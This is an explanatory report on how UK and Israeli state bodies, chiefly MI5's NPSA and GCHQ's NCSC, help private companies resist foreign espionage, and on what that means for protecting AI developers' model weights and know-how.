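# How the UK, Israel and other states protect private companies from foreign espionage, and which arrangement suits AI developers

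## Forms of state help against espionage, and who gives them

Protective security means the measures that make a target harder to spy on or attack, covering its people, premises, computers and suppliers. Companies buy or build most of their own. Governments help because some of the thieves work for other governments, and a firm that can keep out ordinary criminals may have little chance against a foreign intelligence service with far greater resources. The US Department of Defense, for example, budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American research organisation RAND (2024) of how to protect advanced AI models from theft.

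State espionage is the theft of secrets by, or on behalf of, a foreign government. Official help against it ranges from free guidance on passwords to state operators working on a company's own servers. The UK and Israel both offer a lot of help, but they divide the work between agencies quite differently. AI developers, the companies that train advanced AI models, have recently joined the firms that might need this help.

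### Routes into a company

RAND listed 38 ways to gain access to an AI model, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in, and found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them somewhere. Most involve one of five routes: the network, the staff, the suppliers, the investors and research partners, or the building. Attackers can use the same routes against any company that has secrets.

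The most familiar route for espionage is through a company's network. In 2024 a suspected China-based group posed as a ChatGPT user and emailed OpenAI staff support requests with malware attached. OpenAI told Fortune (2024) that its filters had stopped the messages before they reached corporate inboxes. According to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), OpenAI executives told employees in April 2023 that a hacker had copied details from an online forum where staff discussed their latest technology, but had not reached the systems where the company builds its models. The executives believed the hacker was a private individual and did not inform the FBI.

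Staff can steal secrets for a foreign buyer that recruited them or a foreign service that placed them in the job. Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019 and began taking documents three years later, while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. He took thousands of pages about the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains large models. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Ding was sentenced to a year less one day in prison on the remaining counts (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026).

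An attacker who controls a supplier may reach all its customers. When hackers struck the Israeli web-hosting firm Signature-IT in November 2023, they disrupted the systems of retailers, food companies and an airline, and in several cases personal data on millions of customers leaked. Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler uses the episode in *Israel is under cyberattack. Why are we still debating a defense law?* to show how damage at one provider spreads. Those attackers caused visible disruption, but a spy could use the same access secretly. An AI developer's exposed suppliers include chip makers, cloud companies and the volunteers who maintain shared machine-learning code.

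Investors and research partners are harder to guard against because the company chooses to give them access. A shareholder may see board papers, and a university collaborator may need the code. RAND includes investor vetting in its second-highest level of security, which goes well beyond what an ordinary firm does.

Attackers can also use physical access. RAND noted that a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. In September 2026 OpenAI found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference-room television, as ABC News reported in *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). According to the FBI's complaint, one of the company's engineers was near the room about six times that month, without authority to use it. OpenAI dismissed the engineer and said it had no indication that he had taken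 weights, source code or customer data.

It is unsettled whether a foreign state was involved in the recorder case. Prosecutors allege contacts with the Saudi royal family and plane tickets bought by a Saudi military official, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026), but the charge is illegal interception. The defence says prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work for Saudi Arabia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors reply that they are still investigating. The trial begins on 20 January 2027.

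As the Ding ruling and OpenAI's guess about its 2023 intruder show, a company under attack may not know who the attacker is working for, and a court may never establish it. Help that starts only after someone has proved a state's involvement will therefore often come too late. Public cases are also a poor guide to how common state espionage is. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

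### What an AI developer has to lose

Like other software firms, an AI developer holds source code, customer data and business plans. Its distinctive asset is the model weights, the trained numbers that encode what a model can do, and anyone who copies them has the model. RAND quoted estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Those prices date from 2024, but a thief still avoids the much larger expense of training. A thief can also run the copy without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

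Spies also target know-how. In a follow-up study, RAND argued that algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress, are much harder to contain than weights because they sit in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. None of the OpenAI and Google cases above involved a known theft of weights, but the forum, the Google documents and the conference room all held know-how.

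A rival can also learn from a model without breaking in, through distillation, in which it sends the model a very large number of questions and trains a second model to reproduce the answers. Much distillation is ordinary engineering. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling its larger ones, and that academics use the method in research. The dispute is over distillation against the developer's wishes. The campaigns that came to light in February 2026 relied on fraudulent accounts and infrastructure for evading detection, according to Just Security. In September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024, as Defense One reported in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

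Someone who copies a model's weights has the model itself, whereas distillation produces an imitation, probably a weaker one. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in April 2026 that foreign distillers could not replicate the full capabilities of the originals but could sell something similar for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Locked rooms, staff vetting and isolated networks all help against the theft of weights, because the thief has to get into the developer's systems. These measures do little to stop distillers, who come in as customers, so the developer has to spot suspicious accounts and limit what each one can extract. Most of the help that governments offer companies was designed for break-ins and disloyal staff, so it is far more relevant to protecting weights and know-how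 than to preventing distillation.

### Six forms of help

State help against espionage takes six forms, listed below in order of increasing state power. They differ in what the state does if, for example, someone signs in to an engineer's account at a 300-person company at three in the morning, from a country where the company has no staff.

| Form | What the state does | After the suspicious login |
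|---|---|---|
| Advice | Offers general guidance, which the company may ignore | No official knows about the login. The IT manager follows published guidance on locking the account and checking the logs. |
| Warning | Tells particular companies about a particular threat | An agency rings to say that a foreign service uses the internet address behind the login. |
| Technical service | Runs a security tool for companies that sign up | A state-run filter stops the engineer's laptop from contacting the intruder's server. |
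| Binding duty | Sets legal requirements for a whole class of companies | The company must report the login by a deadline, and risks a fine if it never required a second login check. |
| Direction | Orders one company to take or stop a particular measure | An official orders the company to disconnect the affected server tonight. |
| Intervention | Puts its own operators onto the company's systems | State operators search the network and remove the intruder themselves. |

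This ranking is by power, and a less powerful form of help may be more useful. A phone call giving this company the right address might help it more than a year of compliance paperwork. A company can also receive several forms of help in one night, such as a warning from an agency at four o'clock and state operators at nine. The top of the scale is harder to rank because a company that invites state operators in may keep more control than one that receives a direction.

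Duties and directions often depend on designation, a legal decision that a company, or a kind of company, is essential. A firm outside the designated group can usually get advice, but the state may have no power to direct it and no obligation to respond when it asks for help.

### Who does what in the UK and Israel

In the UK, two of the three main bodies belong to intelligence services:

- The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) is part of MI5, the domestic security service. It advises businesses and universities on physical and personnel security.
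- The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and deals with computers and networks.
- The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models and works with their developers. It shares a research programme on protecting weights with the NCSC and the science and technology ministry, which the UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026) introduced to industry.

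The NPSA was created in 2023 to replace a body concerned with critical national infrastructure. Its remit is now much wider, according to MI5's *Protective security*, and it advises firms including start-ups. An AI developer can therefore get its guidance without being designated as critical national infrastructure.

Israel splits the job by type of organisation. As Shwartz Altshuler, a fellow at the Israel Democracy Institute, describes it:

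- Shin Bet, the domestic security service, oversees critical infrastructure.
- The Israel National Cyber Directorate (INCD), a civilian agency under the prime minister, is responsible for other bodies.
- Government ministries answer to their own dedicated cyber units.
- Sector regulators supervise some private industries, finance among them.

Many businesses fall under none of these. Shwartz Altshuler was writing in support of a draft law to close this gap, and so had reason to stress it. But Israel's State Comptroller has also warned repeatedly about weak protection in these organisations.

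One reason to take security advice from intelligence agencies is that they know what the attackers are doing. An agency that follows foreign intelligence officers learns which companies interest them, and one that intercepts communications may see an attack in preparation. MI5 says the NPSA draws on the latest intelligence for its advice. For defence against capable states, RAND also recommended security teams and testers with experience of intelligence agencies, which few people get anywhere else.

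Help from an intelligence service has drawbacks. The service cannot pass on everything it knows without exposing how it knows it. It may also want to keep a software flaw secret for its own operations when a company would want the flaw fixed. And a company that opens its systems to the service has to trust it. RAND assumed in most of its analysis that the thief was a foreign state, but cautioned that weights would be much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets. A civilian agency like the INCD avoids some of that suspicion, but has to get much of its intelligence elsewhere.

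### RAND's five security levels

Before 2024, AI companies had begun to promise security in proportion to the risks of their models, but they had no shared way of saying how much security that was. RAND supplied one. Its authors interviewed security specialists from government, industry and the AI companies, sorted attackers into five grades by resources and skill, and defined a security level (SL) for each grade:

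- SL1 can likely stop amateurs.
- SL2 can likely stop most professional hackers who are looking for an easy target.
- SL3 can likely stop criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders.
- SL4 can likely stop most standard operations by the leading cyber powers, of the kind that they can mount more than a hundred times a year.
- SL5 could plausibly stop most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

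RAND asked for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. It judged in 2024 that nobody could reach SL5 yet, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

Part of the reason was technical. RAND saw no feasible way to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with off-the-shelf products, so someone would have to develop new ones. The SL5 list also included protection equal to what the US government gives its most tightly held secrets, and governments have long experience of providing that. But the experts disagreed. Some thought SL3 would already hold off every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable ones.

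Since then the discussion has moved from whether SL5 is possible to what it would require. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, on behalf of a non-profit task force, with contributions from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency. They plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people who are years ahead of public expertise and work for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. They propose a network with no outside connections, with the weights held in even more isolated enclaves inside it. A physical cap on outgoing data would keep the weights from leaving even if every other measure failed. They want developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

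Personnel security is the part of the plan where a government looks hardest to replace. Thiergart and colleagues propose that companies run five tiers of vetting, as the nearest private equivalent to a state security clearance. They leave open whether that is good enough, and suggest classified contracts, information sharing or new legal powers if it is not. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, goes further in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposing a national programme that covers hardware, software, personnel and facilities.

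The task force sees SL5 as mainly for companies close to automating AI research, and it cites OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028. On that timeline, a secure site that opens in 2029 could be late.

### Five questions for any arrangement

National arrangements differ so much in law and vocabulary that comparing them agency by agency leads nowhere. Five questions work better.

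1. Does it cover AI developers? Many powers and services reach only designated companies, and legislators drew up most of the lists with power stations and banks in mind.
2. Would it stop a top-tier state, meaning the SL5 attacker? Coverage alone does not settle this. RAND noted that several foreign agencies could, by official US estimates, penetrate American critical infrastructure, and concluded that the rules and resources for those sectors were not enough to keep foreign states out reliably.
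3. Who decides? It may be the company, a regulator, a minister or an intelligence service, and it matters whether anyone can appeal.
4. Who pays? Advice is cheap for everybody. A duty to rebuild a data centre could cost a developer a great deal, and an unfunded order may produce grudging compliance.
5. What does the company give up? It could be confidential information, freedom in hiring, speed, or control of its own servers. In a study of policy options for the US government, RAND warned that overly strict security requirements could hold back innovation and shut out small firms, but also doubted that voluntary commitments would hold up under competition.

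## Security advice to companies from MI5's protective arm

A national technical authority holds the UK government's expertise on one subject and publishes advice on it. The NCSC has this role for cyber security, and the NPSA has it for physical and personnel security, which includes locks, visitors, hiring and disloyal staff. The NPSA also writes guidance with the UK National Authority for Counter Eavesdropping, which covers hidden microphones and similar threats. "Authority" in these titles means expertise, and the NPSA cannot fine companies or order them to change their security.

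The NPSA's predecessor, the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, was set up in 2007. According to the NPSA, the centre worked mainly on terrorist threats to critical national infrastructure, meaning the systems daily life depends on, such as power, water and transport. The NPSA took over its duties on 13 March 2023, according to Moore's *National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) launched as it absorbs responsibilities of CPNI* (2023).

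The government widened the remit because states engaged in theft had shifted to other targets. The NPSA now rates state theft of British science and technology as great a threat as terrorism against infrastructure and public places. Much of that science is done in universities and young companies, which are not usually considered infrastructure. Under the old remit, a ten-person AI start-up would have been an unusual organisation to advise, even if its code was valuable. Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, said at the launch that many of these universities and companies might have to think about national security for the first time.

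The NPSA's guidance is voluntary, so each company decides how much of it to follow and pays for the measures it adopts. A regulator could later make some of that guidance binding. In June 2026 the government told Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy that a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would set requirements for operators of essential services, and that regulators would issue the detailed guidance. The NPSA's role was to help infrastructure operators and other companies understand what the state expects of them at their sites.

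The NPSA delivers most of its advice through campaigns and a website, with some face-to-face contact with industry, so most companies first get help from MI5 by downloading guidance.

### Secure Innovation, step by step

The main download for a young technology company is the NPSA and NCSC's *Secure Innovation*, a booklet for founders. Its advice comes to seven steps:

1. Make one board member responsible for security, so that the subject comes up while the company is still making its business decisions.
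2. List the assets that the company could not survive losing, which may be people, premises, products or knowledge. Then work out who might want each one and how likely they are to get it. An AI developer's list would probably start with its model weights and training code.
3. Put a barrier around each of those assets. Only people who need it should get in, through swipe cards, for example, or limits on who holds administrator rights. The basic computer measures also belong here: a firewall, antivirus software, prompt updates, and a second login check on important accounts.
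4. Before taking on an investor, supplier or research partner, ask why the company is collaborating, who the other side is, what it will see and how the contract protects the rest.
5. Screen new staff, including temporary and contract workers, with stricter checks for jobs that could do more damage. The checks may cover identity, right to work, employment history, finances, criminal records and what is publicly known about the person.
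6. Plan for travel and foreign expansion. Some countries' laws let the government read data that a company stores there or sends through their networks, and some technology needs a UK export licence before it leaves.
7. Assume that someone will get in eventually. Write down whom to call and who takes the decisions, and watch for unusual behaviour by computers and by staff.

The NPSA and NCSC admit that a small company cannot protect everything against every threat, so their advice puts the list of assets early.

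The booklet's best case study concerns the fourth step. A British engineering company accepted a takeover offer from an overseas investor. Before the sale closed, the company agreed to train the buyer and reveal technology in return for part of the price. Two years later the buyer had still not completed the deal and blamed its home government for withholding approval. By then the British company had lost its licence to make military equipment for Western powers because of its links with the investor, and it was facing insolvency. No break-in was involved, and the company might have been saved by a contract that held back the technology until the money arrived, which would not have required a security budget.

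The NPSA and NCSC call the computer measures a minimum. On RAND's five-level scale, they would protect an AI developer from amateurs and perhaps some professional hackers looking for an easy target, but they are nowhere near enough to stop a top-tier state. The advice on partners is more ambitious. RAND includes investor vetting only at its second-highest level, while Secure Innovation asks for some form of it even from companies that may not yet have an office.

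The other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) have shared the campaign since 2024. NPSA's *Secure Innovation* web page describes it as a Five Eyes campaign that the NPSA and NCSC deliver in the UK, and includes a second booklet for early-stage investors. Shared advice helps a start-up with a London office and Californian investors, because the founders and investors can work from the same list of questions.

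### Part-funded security reviews

Since July 2025 the government has also subsidised security reviews, in which a security professional visits the company. The company pays £500 of the £3,000 cost, according to Innovate UK's *Secure Innovation Security Reviews*. Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, runs the scheme, and the NPSA, the NCSC and the business department fund it. Applicants must be UK companies with fewer than 250 staff and work in a sensitive or strategically important sector, such as AI.

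A successful applicant picks a reviewer from an approved list. Every reviewer on it has a recognised security qualification and has passed a test on the NPSA and NCSC's framework. After the company does some preparatory work, the reviewer visits the site and examines who is responsible for security, how staff think about it, what protects the computers, how the company chooses suppliers and partners, and what it would do in an emergency. The reviewer then writes a report with recommendations, and checks on progress six months later.

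The £3,000 covers only advice, so the company has to pay for any new locks or software. It does get a £300 voucher towards Cyber Essentials, a basic certificate that the NCSC recommends for every organisation. The review does not include penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break in.

Ministers date the scheme's pilot to 2023, though the University of Bristol's *UKRI Innovate UK secure innovations grant supported pilot initiative now open* (2024) shows that applications were open until the end of March 2024. The full launch in July 2025 offered up to 500 reviews. The current round has more than 300 grants and closes on 31 January 2027. The government plans to support up to 1,000 companies in total by 2029. If companies take every place, the grants will cost £2.5 million.

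All these figures are for places on offer. Innovate UK does not say how many reviews have been completed. Business West's *New secure innovation service earns strong endorsement*, an article promoting the scheme, reports that firms from all over the country had signed up but gives no number.

The staff limit also excludes the largest AI developers, which have thousands of employees, from the subsidised review. They can still use the published guidance and talk to the NPSA, and they could easily afford a review without the subsidy. A more serious problem is that the review suits a different kind of target.

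Innovate UK says even a small company has reason to defend itself against a foreign state, because spies weigh risk against benefit when they choose a target. They are less likely to choose a company that is harder to steal from and more likely to notice them. This makes sense for a firm with many rivals doing similar work, because the spies can target one of the others. But only a few companies have frontier model weights, so a foreign service that wants them has few alternatives and may accept much more risk to get them.

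### Recruitment through networking sites

The NPSA specialises in personnel security, which the internet has made harder. Foreign intelligence officers once had to meet possible recruits in person, but they can now send hundreds of friendly messages from abroad at almost no cost and without risking arrest. By 2023 suspected Chinese agents had covertly approached more than 20,000 people in the UK online, mainly through sites such as LinkedIn, according to McCallum's figures in Edgar's *UK Businesses in Crosshairs of Foreign Espionage, Warns MI5 Director*. That was double MI5's previous figure. The total counts approaches, and most of those people may have ignored the message.

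The law firm Mishcon de Reya describes how an approach develops in *The spy who LinkedIn'd me*. Someone with a plausible job at a consultancy or think tank gets in touch and offers freelance work, perhaps with a paid trip. The first tasks are harmless, and by the time later ones call for inside information, the target has already taken money. MI5 has named two LinkedIn profiles that it believes Chinese intelligence used in this way. In June 2026 the Five Eyes agencies warned that Chinese spies were aggressively using online job platforms to recruit people with access to sensitive information. China's embassy in London called the warning a fabrication.

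The NPSA's Think Before You Link campaign teaches people to spot a false online profile, report it and drop the contact. AI developers need this advice more than most companies because their researchers often list their employer and speciality in public, and much of what a rival would want to know is in their heads. An engineer on an hour-long paid "consultancy" call could explain why a training run failed without sending any files that the security team might notice.

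Checks at hiring do not help much with this. The NPSA and NCSC describe screening as a snapshot and advise companies to keep talking to staff, train them and watch for changes. The Google engineer Linwei Ding began taking documents three years after he joined, so screening him when he was hired would have found nothing.

*Secure Innovation* describes a similar case at an American agrochemical company. An employee allegedly stayed in touch with Chinese officials about possible jobs for two years and travelled to China for interviews, where he hinted that he could reproduce his employer's technology. He then resigned, copied files to a memory card and bought a one-way ticket. Officials stopped him before he boarded. The NPSA and NCSC argue that good monitoring of travel, computer use and memory cards could have detected this earlier.

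This kind of monitoring can damage morale. The NPSA and NCSC recommend responding supportively when someone starts behaving out of character, because this can build trust and the right attitude towards security. They also advise companies to make reporting concerns easy, routine and blame-free. In 2020 a Tesla employee refused a bribe to install malware at one of the company's factories and reported the offer to Tesla. The FBI then arrested the man who had made it.

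### The Espionage Alert of September 2026

On 30 September 2026 MI5 went beyond general advice and published an Espionage Alert about a specific organisation, the China General Technology Research Institute (CGTRI). It was the first alert MI5 had released to the public on its own. MI5 alleged that the institute had very strong ties to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, and existed mainly to fund academic research that would make the ministry better at spying. The subjects included AI, cybersecurity, covert communications and steganography (hiding messages inside ordinary files or objects).

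AsiaOne's *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026) reports MI5's statement that more than 100 UK-based academics had contributed to projects the institute funded. MI5 accepted that many academics and universities had acted in good faith, and that some may not have known where the money came from. China's embassy called the allegations "imaginary and purely fabricated" and formally protested. Outsiders can do little to settle the dispute because the intelligence behind such alerts is secret.

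MI5 advised universities to immediately review any current or planned work with the institute, and told academics who continued research funded by the institute to take their own legal advice. Security minister Dan Jarvis went further, writing to the heads of all UK universities to make sure their staff ended any relationship with it.

Although MI5 ordered nobody to do anything, the alert changed the legal position of everyone who read it. Stan (2026), in *'Imaginary and purely fabricated'*, sets out the two offences in the National Security Act 2023 that MI5 drew to academics' attention. One covers accepting a material benefit from a foreign intelligence service. The other covers conduct likely to give such a service material help, if the person knows this or ought reasonably to know it. An academic who could have argued in August that the institute looked like any other funder would have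 found that defence much harder to make after 30 September.

The alert is also easier to act on than a booklet. A university can search its grants for one name in an afternoon, and so can an AI developer that sponsors academics or publishes with them. But the alert covers only that name. If the ministry set up another institute, partners would have to rely on the slower checks in *Secure Innovation* until MI5 noticed the new one. The alert concerned research that academics had done for a foreign funder, and MI5 did not allege that anybody had stolen secrets from a British company.

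### The AI Threat Assessment Centre

Two weeks later, on 13 October, McCallum announced that MI5 had a new AI Threat Assessment Centre, which draws on experts from AISI, the NCSC and the National Crime Agency, which deals with serious and organised crime. MI5 already had similar centres for terrorism and state threats. McCallum said the new one would "separate the bluster from the realities" and give the government a single account of the danger, where departments might otherwise offer competing ones (Constantin, 2026, *MI5 opens an AI threat centre*).

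The centre therefore serves the government. McCallum's examples were mostly about people misusing AI: terrorists planning attacks, propaganda tailored to each reader, drones and, his greatest worry, biological weapons. He also said that MI5's caseload of state threats had quadrupled in ten years, and Khanna (2026), in *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head*, names Russia, Iran and China among the states behind the rise. But the published accounts of the speech mention no role for the centre in advising AI developers or protecting their models from theft.

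The centre could still help companies indirectly. The NPSA bases its guidance on MI5's understanding of the threat, and a team that studies AI full time should improve that understanding. AISI's experts know how developers work, which few intelligence officers do. Whether any of this reaches a company's security team will depend on how much the centre can release, which McCallum did not specify.

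### Evidence of effect

When the NPSA started, it aimed to reach ten times more customers by 2025 than it had then. It did not give a starting figure with this aim or define "customer", and there seems to be no public count for 2025, so people outside government cannot tell whether it succeeded. Even a tenfold rise would show only that the advice had reached more people, some of whom might not have read it.

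There is slightly more evidence about the security reviews. After the pilot, 98% of companies said they now knew enough to identify the threats to their business, and the same share committed to doing more about them, according to the UK government's *New backing for small businesses to protect their intellectual property*. But those companies had asked for help and had just received it, and they could make a commitment without following through. Business West similarly reports that participants in the full scheme praised their reviewers and mentioned threats they had not considered before. This suggests that participants learn from the reviews, but it does not show that they improved their security.

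The six-month follow-up could show that. Innovate UK says the bodies behind the scheme will use the data they collect to assess changes in behaviour. If they published the share of recommendations that companies had carried out after six months, it would be the first real measure of the scheme's effect. It would be imperfect, though, because companies keen enough to apply might have improved anyway. A fairer test would compare them with eligible companies that applied after the money ran out.

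NPSA figures from 2025 suggest that many companies have yet to act on its advice. 55% did not screen new staff before hiring them, and 39% had only one security measure of any kind. The government did not say which companies these were. Without an earlier figure, nobody can tell whether two years of NPSA advice had made a difference.

One weakness of a purely advisory model is that it reaches only willing companies. To get a review, a company must declare that it is ready to spend time, and possibly money, on security. A founder who is running out of cash and has an offer from a questionable investor has good reason not to apply. Chatham House's *China spy case shows the UK must do more* (2025) says that businesses and universities are struggling to balance the rewards of dealing with China against the risks, and that Chinese intelligence officers see both as soft targets. The reviewer follows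 up after six months, but the scheme does not require companies to carry out the recommendations or audit whether they have. For that reason, Innovate UK does not issue a logo to companies that have had a review.

The case for leaving the NPSA without enforcement powers is that people are franker with an adviser who cannot punish them. A founder can show the reviewer an unlocked server room or admit to doubts about an engineer without risking a fine. The report is confidential, and only selected officials at the funding bodies and Innovate UK see it. If the NPSA could issue orders, companies would bring lawyers to the meeting. This argument is plausible, though nobody seems to have tested it, and advice is less separate from enforcement than it appears. The NPSA is part of MI5, which investigates people, and in September MI5 combined its advice to academics with a reminder that they could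 face prosecution.

For a small company, the argument for trust seems stronger. Most of the loss from a theft would fall on the company itself, so it has good reason to listen, and an inspector would add cost and fear. But if a foreign state copied a leading AI developer's weights, much of the harm could fall on people who had never dealt with the company, so its own interests would justify less security than the public needs. Only public money or a legal requirement can close that gap, however good the advice, and neither has to come from the NPSA. Under the bill that the government described to the Joint Committee, regulators would enforce the rules on essential services, leaving the NPSA free to keep giving advice.

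## Warning and cyber defence from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre

The NPSA writes mostly for whole classes of company. The NCSC also publishes general guidance, but it can tell a single firm that one of its machines looks infected. It runs automated services that firms can join before anything goes wrong, and it has a team that helps during and after serious attacks. All of this is voluntary, and the NCSC does not charge for its own services.

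### From a data feed to a company's inbox

Early Warning is the NCSC's free service for alerting organisations to suspicious activity on their networks. Any UK organisation with a domain name or a static IP address (a fixed number that identifies its internet connection) can join, according to the business guide *New Early Warning service to help defend against cyber attacks*. The Fitzrovia Partnership, a London business group, tells its members that to sign up they need their organisation's name, its public IP addresses and domain names, and contact details for whoever should receive the alerts.

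Suppose an engineer's laptop at a 300-person company has picked up malware that regularly contacts a server abroad. An alert might reach the company like this:

1. A security firm that is watching the server records the IP address of every machine that contacts it, and shares the list with the NCSC.
2. The list joins the NCSC's other feeds, which bring in millions of events a day. An NCSC text reposted by Bournemouth University describes a mix of public, commercial and closed sources and the NCSC's own information, including privileged feeds that companies cannot get elsewhere.
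3. Software filters these events and compares them with the addresses that members have registered. One of them belongs to the company.
4. The system assigns the alert to one of three types, which Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Updates Early Warning Threat Intelligence* lists as signs of an active compromise, links between the company's equipment and malicious activity, and weaknesses such as open ports. The laptop belongs to the first type.
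5. The company's contact gets the news in a daily threat alert. Weaknesses arrive in a separate weekly one.
6. The IT manager investigates. A whole office often shares one public address, so the manager has to search the company's own logs to find the laptop.

If the tip had come from an intelligence source, only the first step would differ. Either way, somebody must already have identified the server as hostile. If a foreign service sets up a new server for each target, those servers may never appear in any feed.

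The service also detects little of what happens in the cloud. If a spy signs in to an engineer's cloud account from abroad, the traffic may never involve an address the company has registered. This affects AI developers because many train models on rented computers whose addresses belong to the cloud provider.

Early Warning alerted 8,500 organisations to a suspected compromise in the year to August 2026 (Constantin 2026, *NCSC annual review*), far more than a team of officials could telephone. It is unclear from this figure how many alerts were correct or how many recipients acted on them.

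### Services built for common attacks

Early Warning is one of the UK's Active Cyber Defence services, most of which date from 2017. In *Introducing Active Cyber Defence 2.0* (August 2024), senior NCSC officials Whitehouse and Ellison wrote that these services aim to reduce harm from "commodity" attacks, the cheap, widely available kind that criminals try on everybody. They added that the NCSC had designed the original services mainly for the public sector.

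A private company gets less help from the NCSC than a local council does. The NCSC's Protective DNS, a filter that stops computers from connecting to known malicious sites, mainly serves public bodies, so an AI developer would have to buy a commercial equivalent. Web Check and Mail Check, which look for weaknesses in websites and email settings, also began as public-sector tools. Companies can use Exercise in a Box, which lets staff rehearse their response to an attack. The NCSC's *Terms and Conditions* lists it as one of the organisation's services.

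Whitehouse and Ellison wanted the next generation of services to cover only what the market could not provide. The NCSC would try to hand most of the successful ones to another part of government or to private firms within three years. This division makes sense for a large AI developer, which can buy the best commercial scanners but not GCHQ's intelligence.

The Cyber Essentials certificate covers firewalls, secure settings, prompt updates, access control, and protection against malware. For the standard certificate, a company answers a questionnaire and an outside body checks the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the company's systems. The company pays for certification in either case.

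The government says organisations with these controls make 92% fewer insurance claims for cyber attacks. Some of that gap is probably because companies that get a certificate are more careful about security anyway. Insurance claims are also a poor measure of espionage, because a company that does not know a spy has copied its files will not make a claim.

An AI developer may benefit more from requiring its suppliers to hold the Cyber Essentials certificate than from holding it itself. In April 2026, security minister Dan Jarvis announced a voluntary Cyber Resilience Pledge (Jarvis, 2026, *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*). Companies that sign it promise to make cyber security a board responsibility, join Early Warning and require their suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials. This requirement could lead a small supplier, such as the firm that maintains a developer's booking system,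 to consider security for the first time.

Under the NCSC's Industry 100 scheme, private companies second staff to the agency, usually part-time, and keep paying their salaries. The NCSC gains specialists who know how a particular industry's systems work, and the company gets an employee who understands how NCSC staff think and knows whom to contact there. An AI developer that took part would give up some of a security engineer's time, and such engineers are scarce. There seems to be no public evidence on whether companies that send people become harder to hack.

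### When a company reports an intrusion

The NCSC cannot help everyone who reports an attack, so it sorts incidents by severity. The IT company Natilik describes the six levels in *NCSC Reports 130% Surge in Nationally Significant Cyber Incidents*. The level also determines who leads the response.

| Category | Typical incident | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| 1. National cyber emergency | Sustained disruption of essential services, or damage to national security, with severe economic or social consequences or loss of life | Ministers and the NCSC |
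| 2. Highly significant | Serious impact on central government, essential services, the economy or much of the population | NCSC |
| 3. Significant | Serious impact on a large organisation or local government | Usually the NCSC |
| 4. Substantial | Serious impact on a medium-sized organisation | NCSC or law enforcement |
| 5. Moderate | Attack on a small organisation | Law enforcement |
| 6. Localised | Attack on an individual | Local police |

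The top three categories together make up the "nationally significant" incidents in the NCSC's figures.

This scale works well for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, because the damage is obvious, but it works less well for quiet theft. If a spy copied the weights of a valuable model from a 40-person start-up, nothing would stop working, and judged only by the company's size, the case could fall into category 5. Law enforcement leads at that level, according to the news digest Briefly's *NCSC demands action amid 50% surge in major UK cyberattacks*. The NCSC could still treat the theft as a matter of national security, but someone would first have to recognise the model's value.

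When the NCSC takes on a case, it mainly advises the victim, shares what it knows about the attacker and coordinates with other parts of government. It does not usually rebuild the network, so the company hires a private response firm, and can choose one that the NCSC has assessed. The company keeps control of its systems and pays for the work. Jarvis said in April that no government could replace the decisions each business has to make.

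### Incident figures and the share linked to states

The NCSC's reporting year runs from September to August. Infosecurity Magazine gives the figures for 2025 and Constantin those for 2026:

| | Year to August 2025 | Year to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 1,727 | 1,831 |
| Incidents that needed NCSC support | 429 | 337 |
| Nationally significant incidents | 204 | 80 |

The NCSC supported about a quarter of reported cases in the first year and fewer than a fifth in the second. In the year to August 2025, the number of nationally significant incidents more than doubled from 89, and it then fell by more than half. Eighteen of the 2025 incidents reached category 2, according to CIR Magazine's *UK hit by four 'highly significant' cyber attacks a week*.

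The fall to 80 may not be due to the NCSC's services, because fewer large criminal campaigns that year or a change in how officials classify cases could produce the same drop. When the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, launched the 2026 figures, he warned that the number of incidents might soon rise at an unprecedented rate because AI lets attackers find old weaknesses at scale, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

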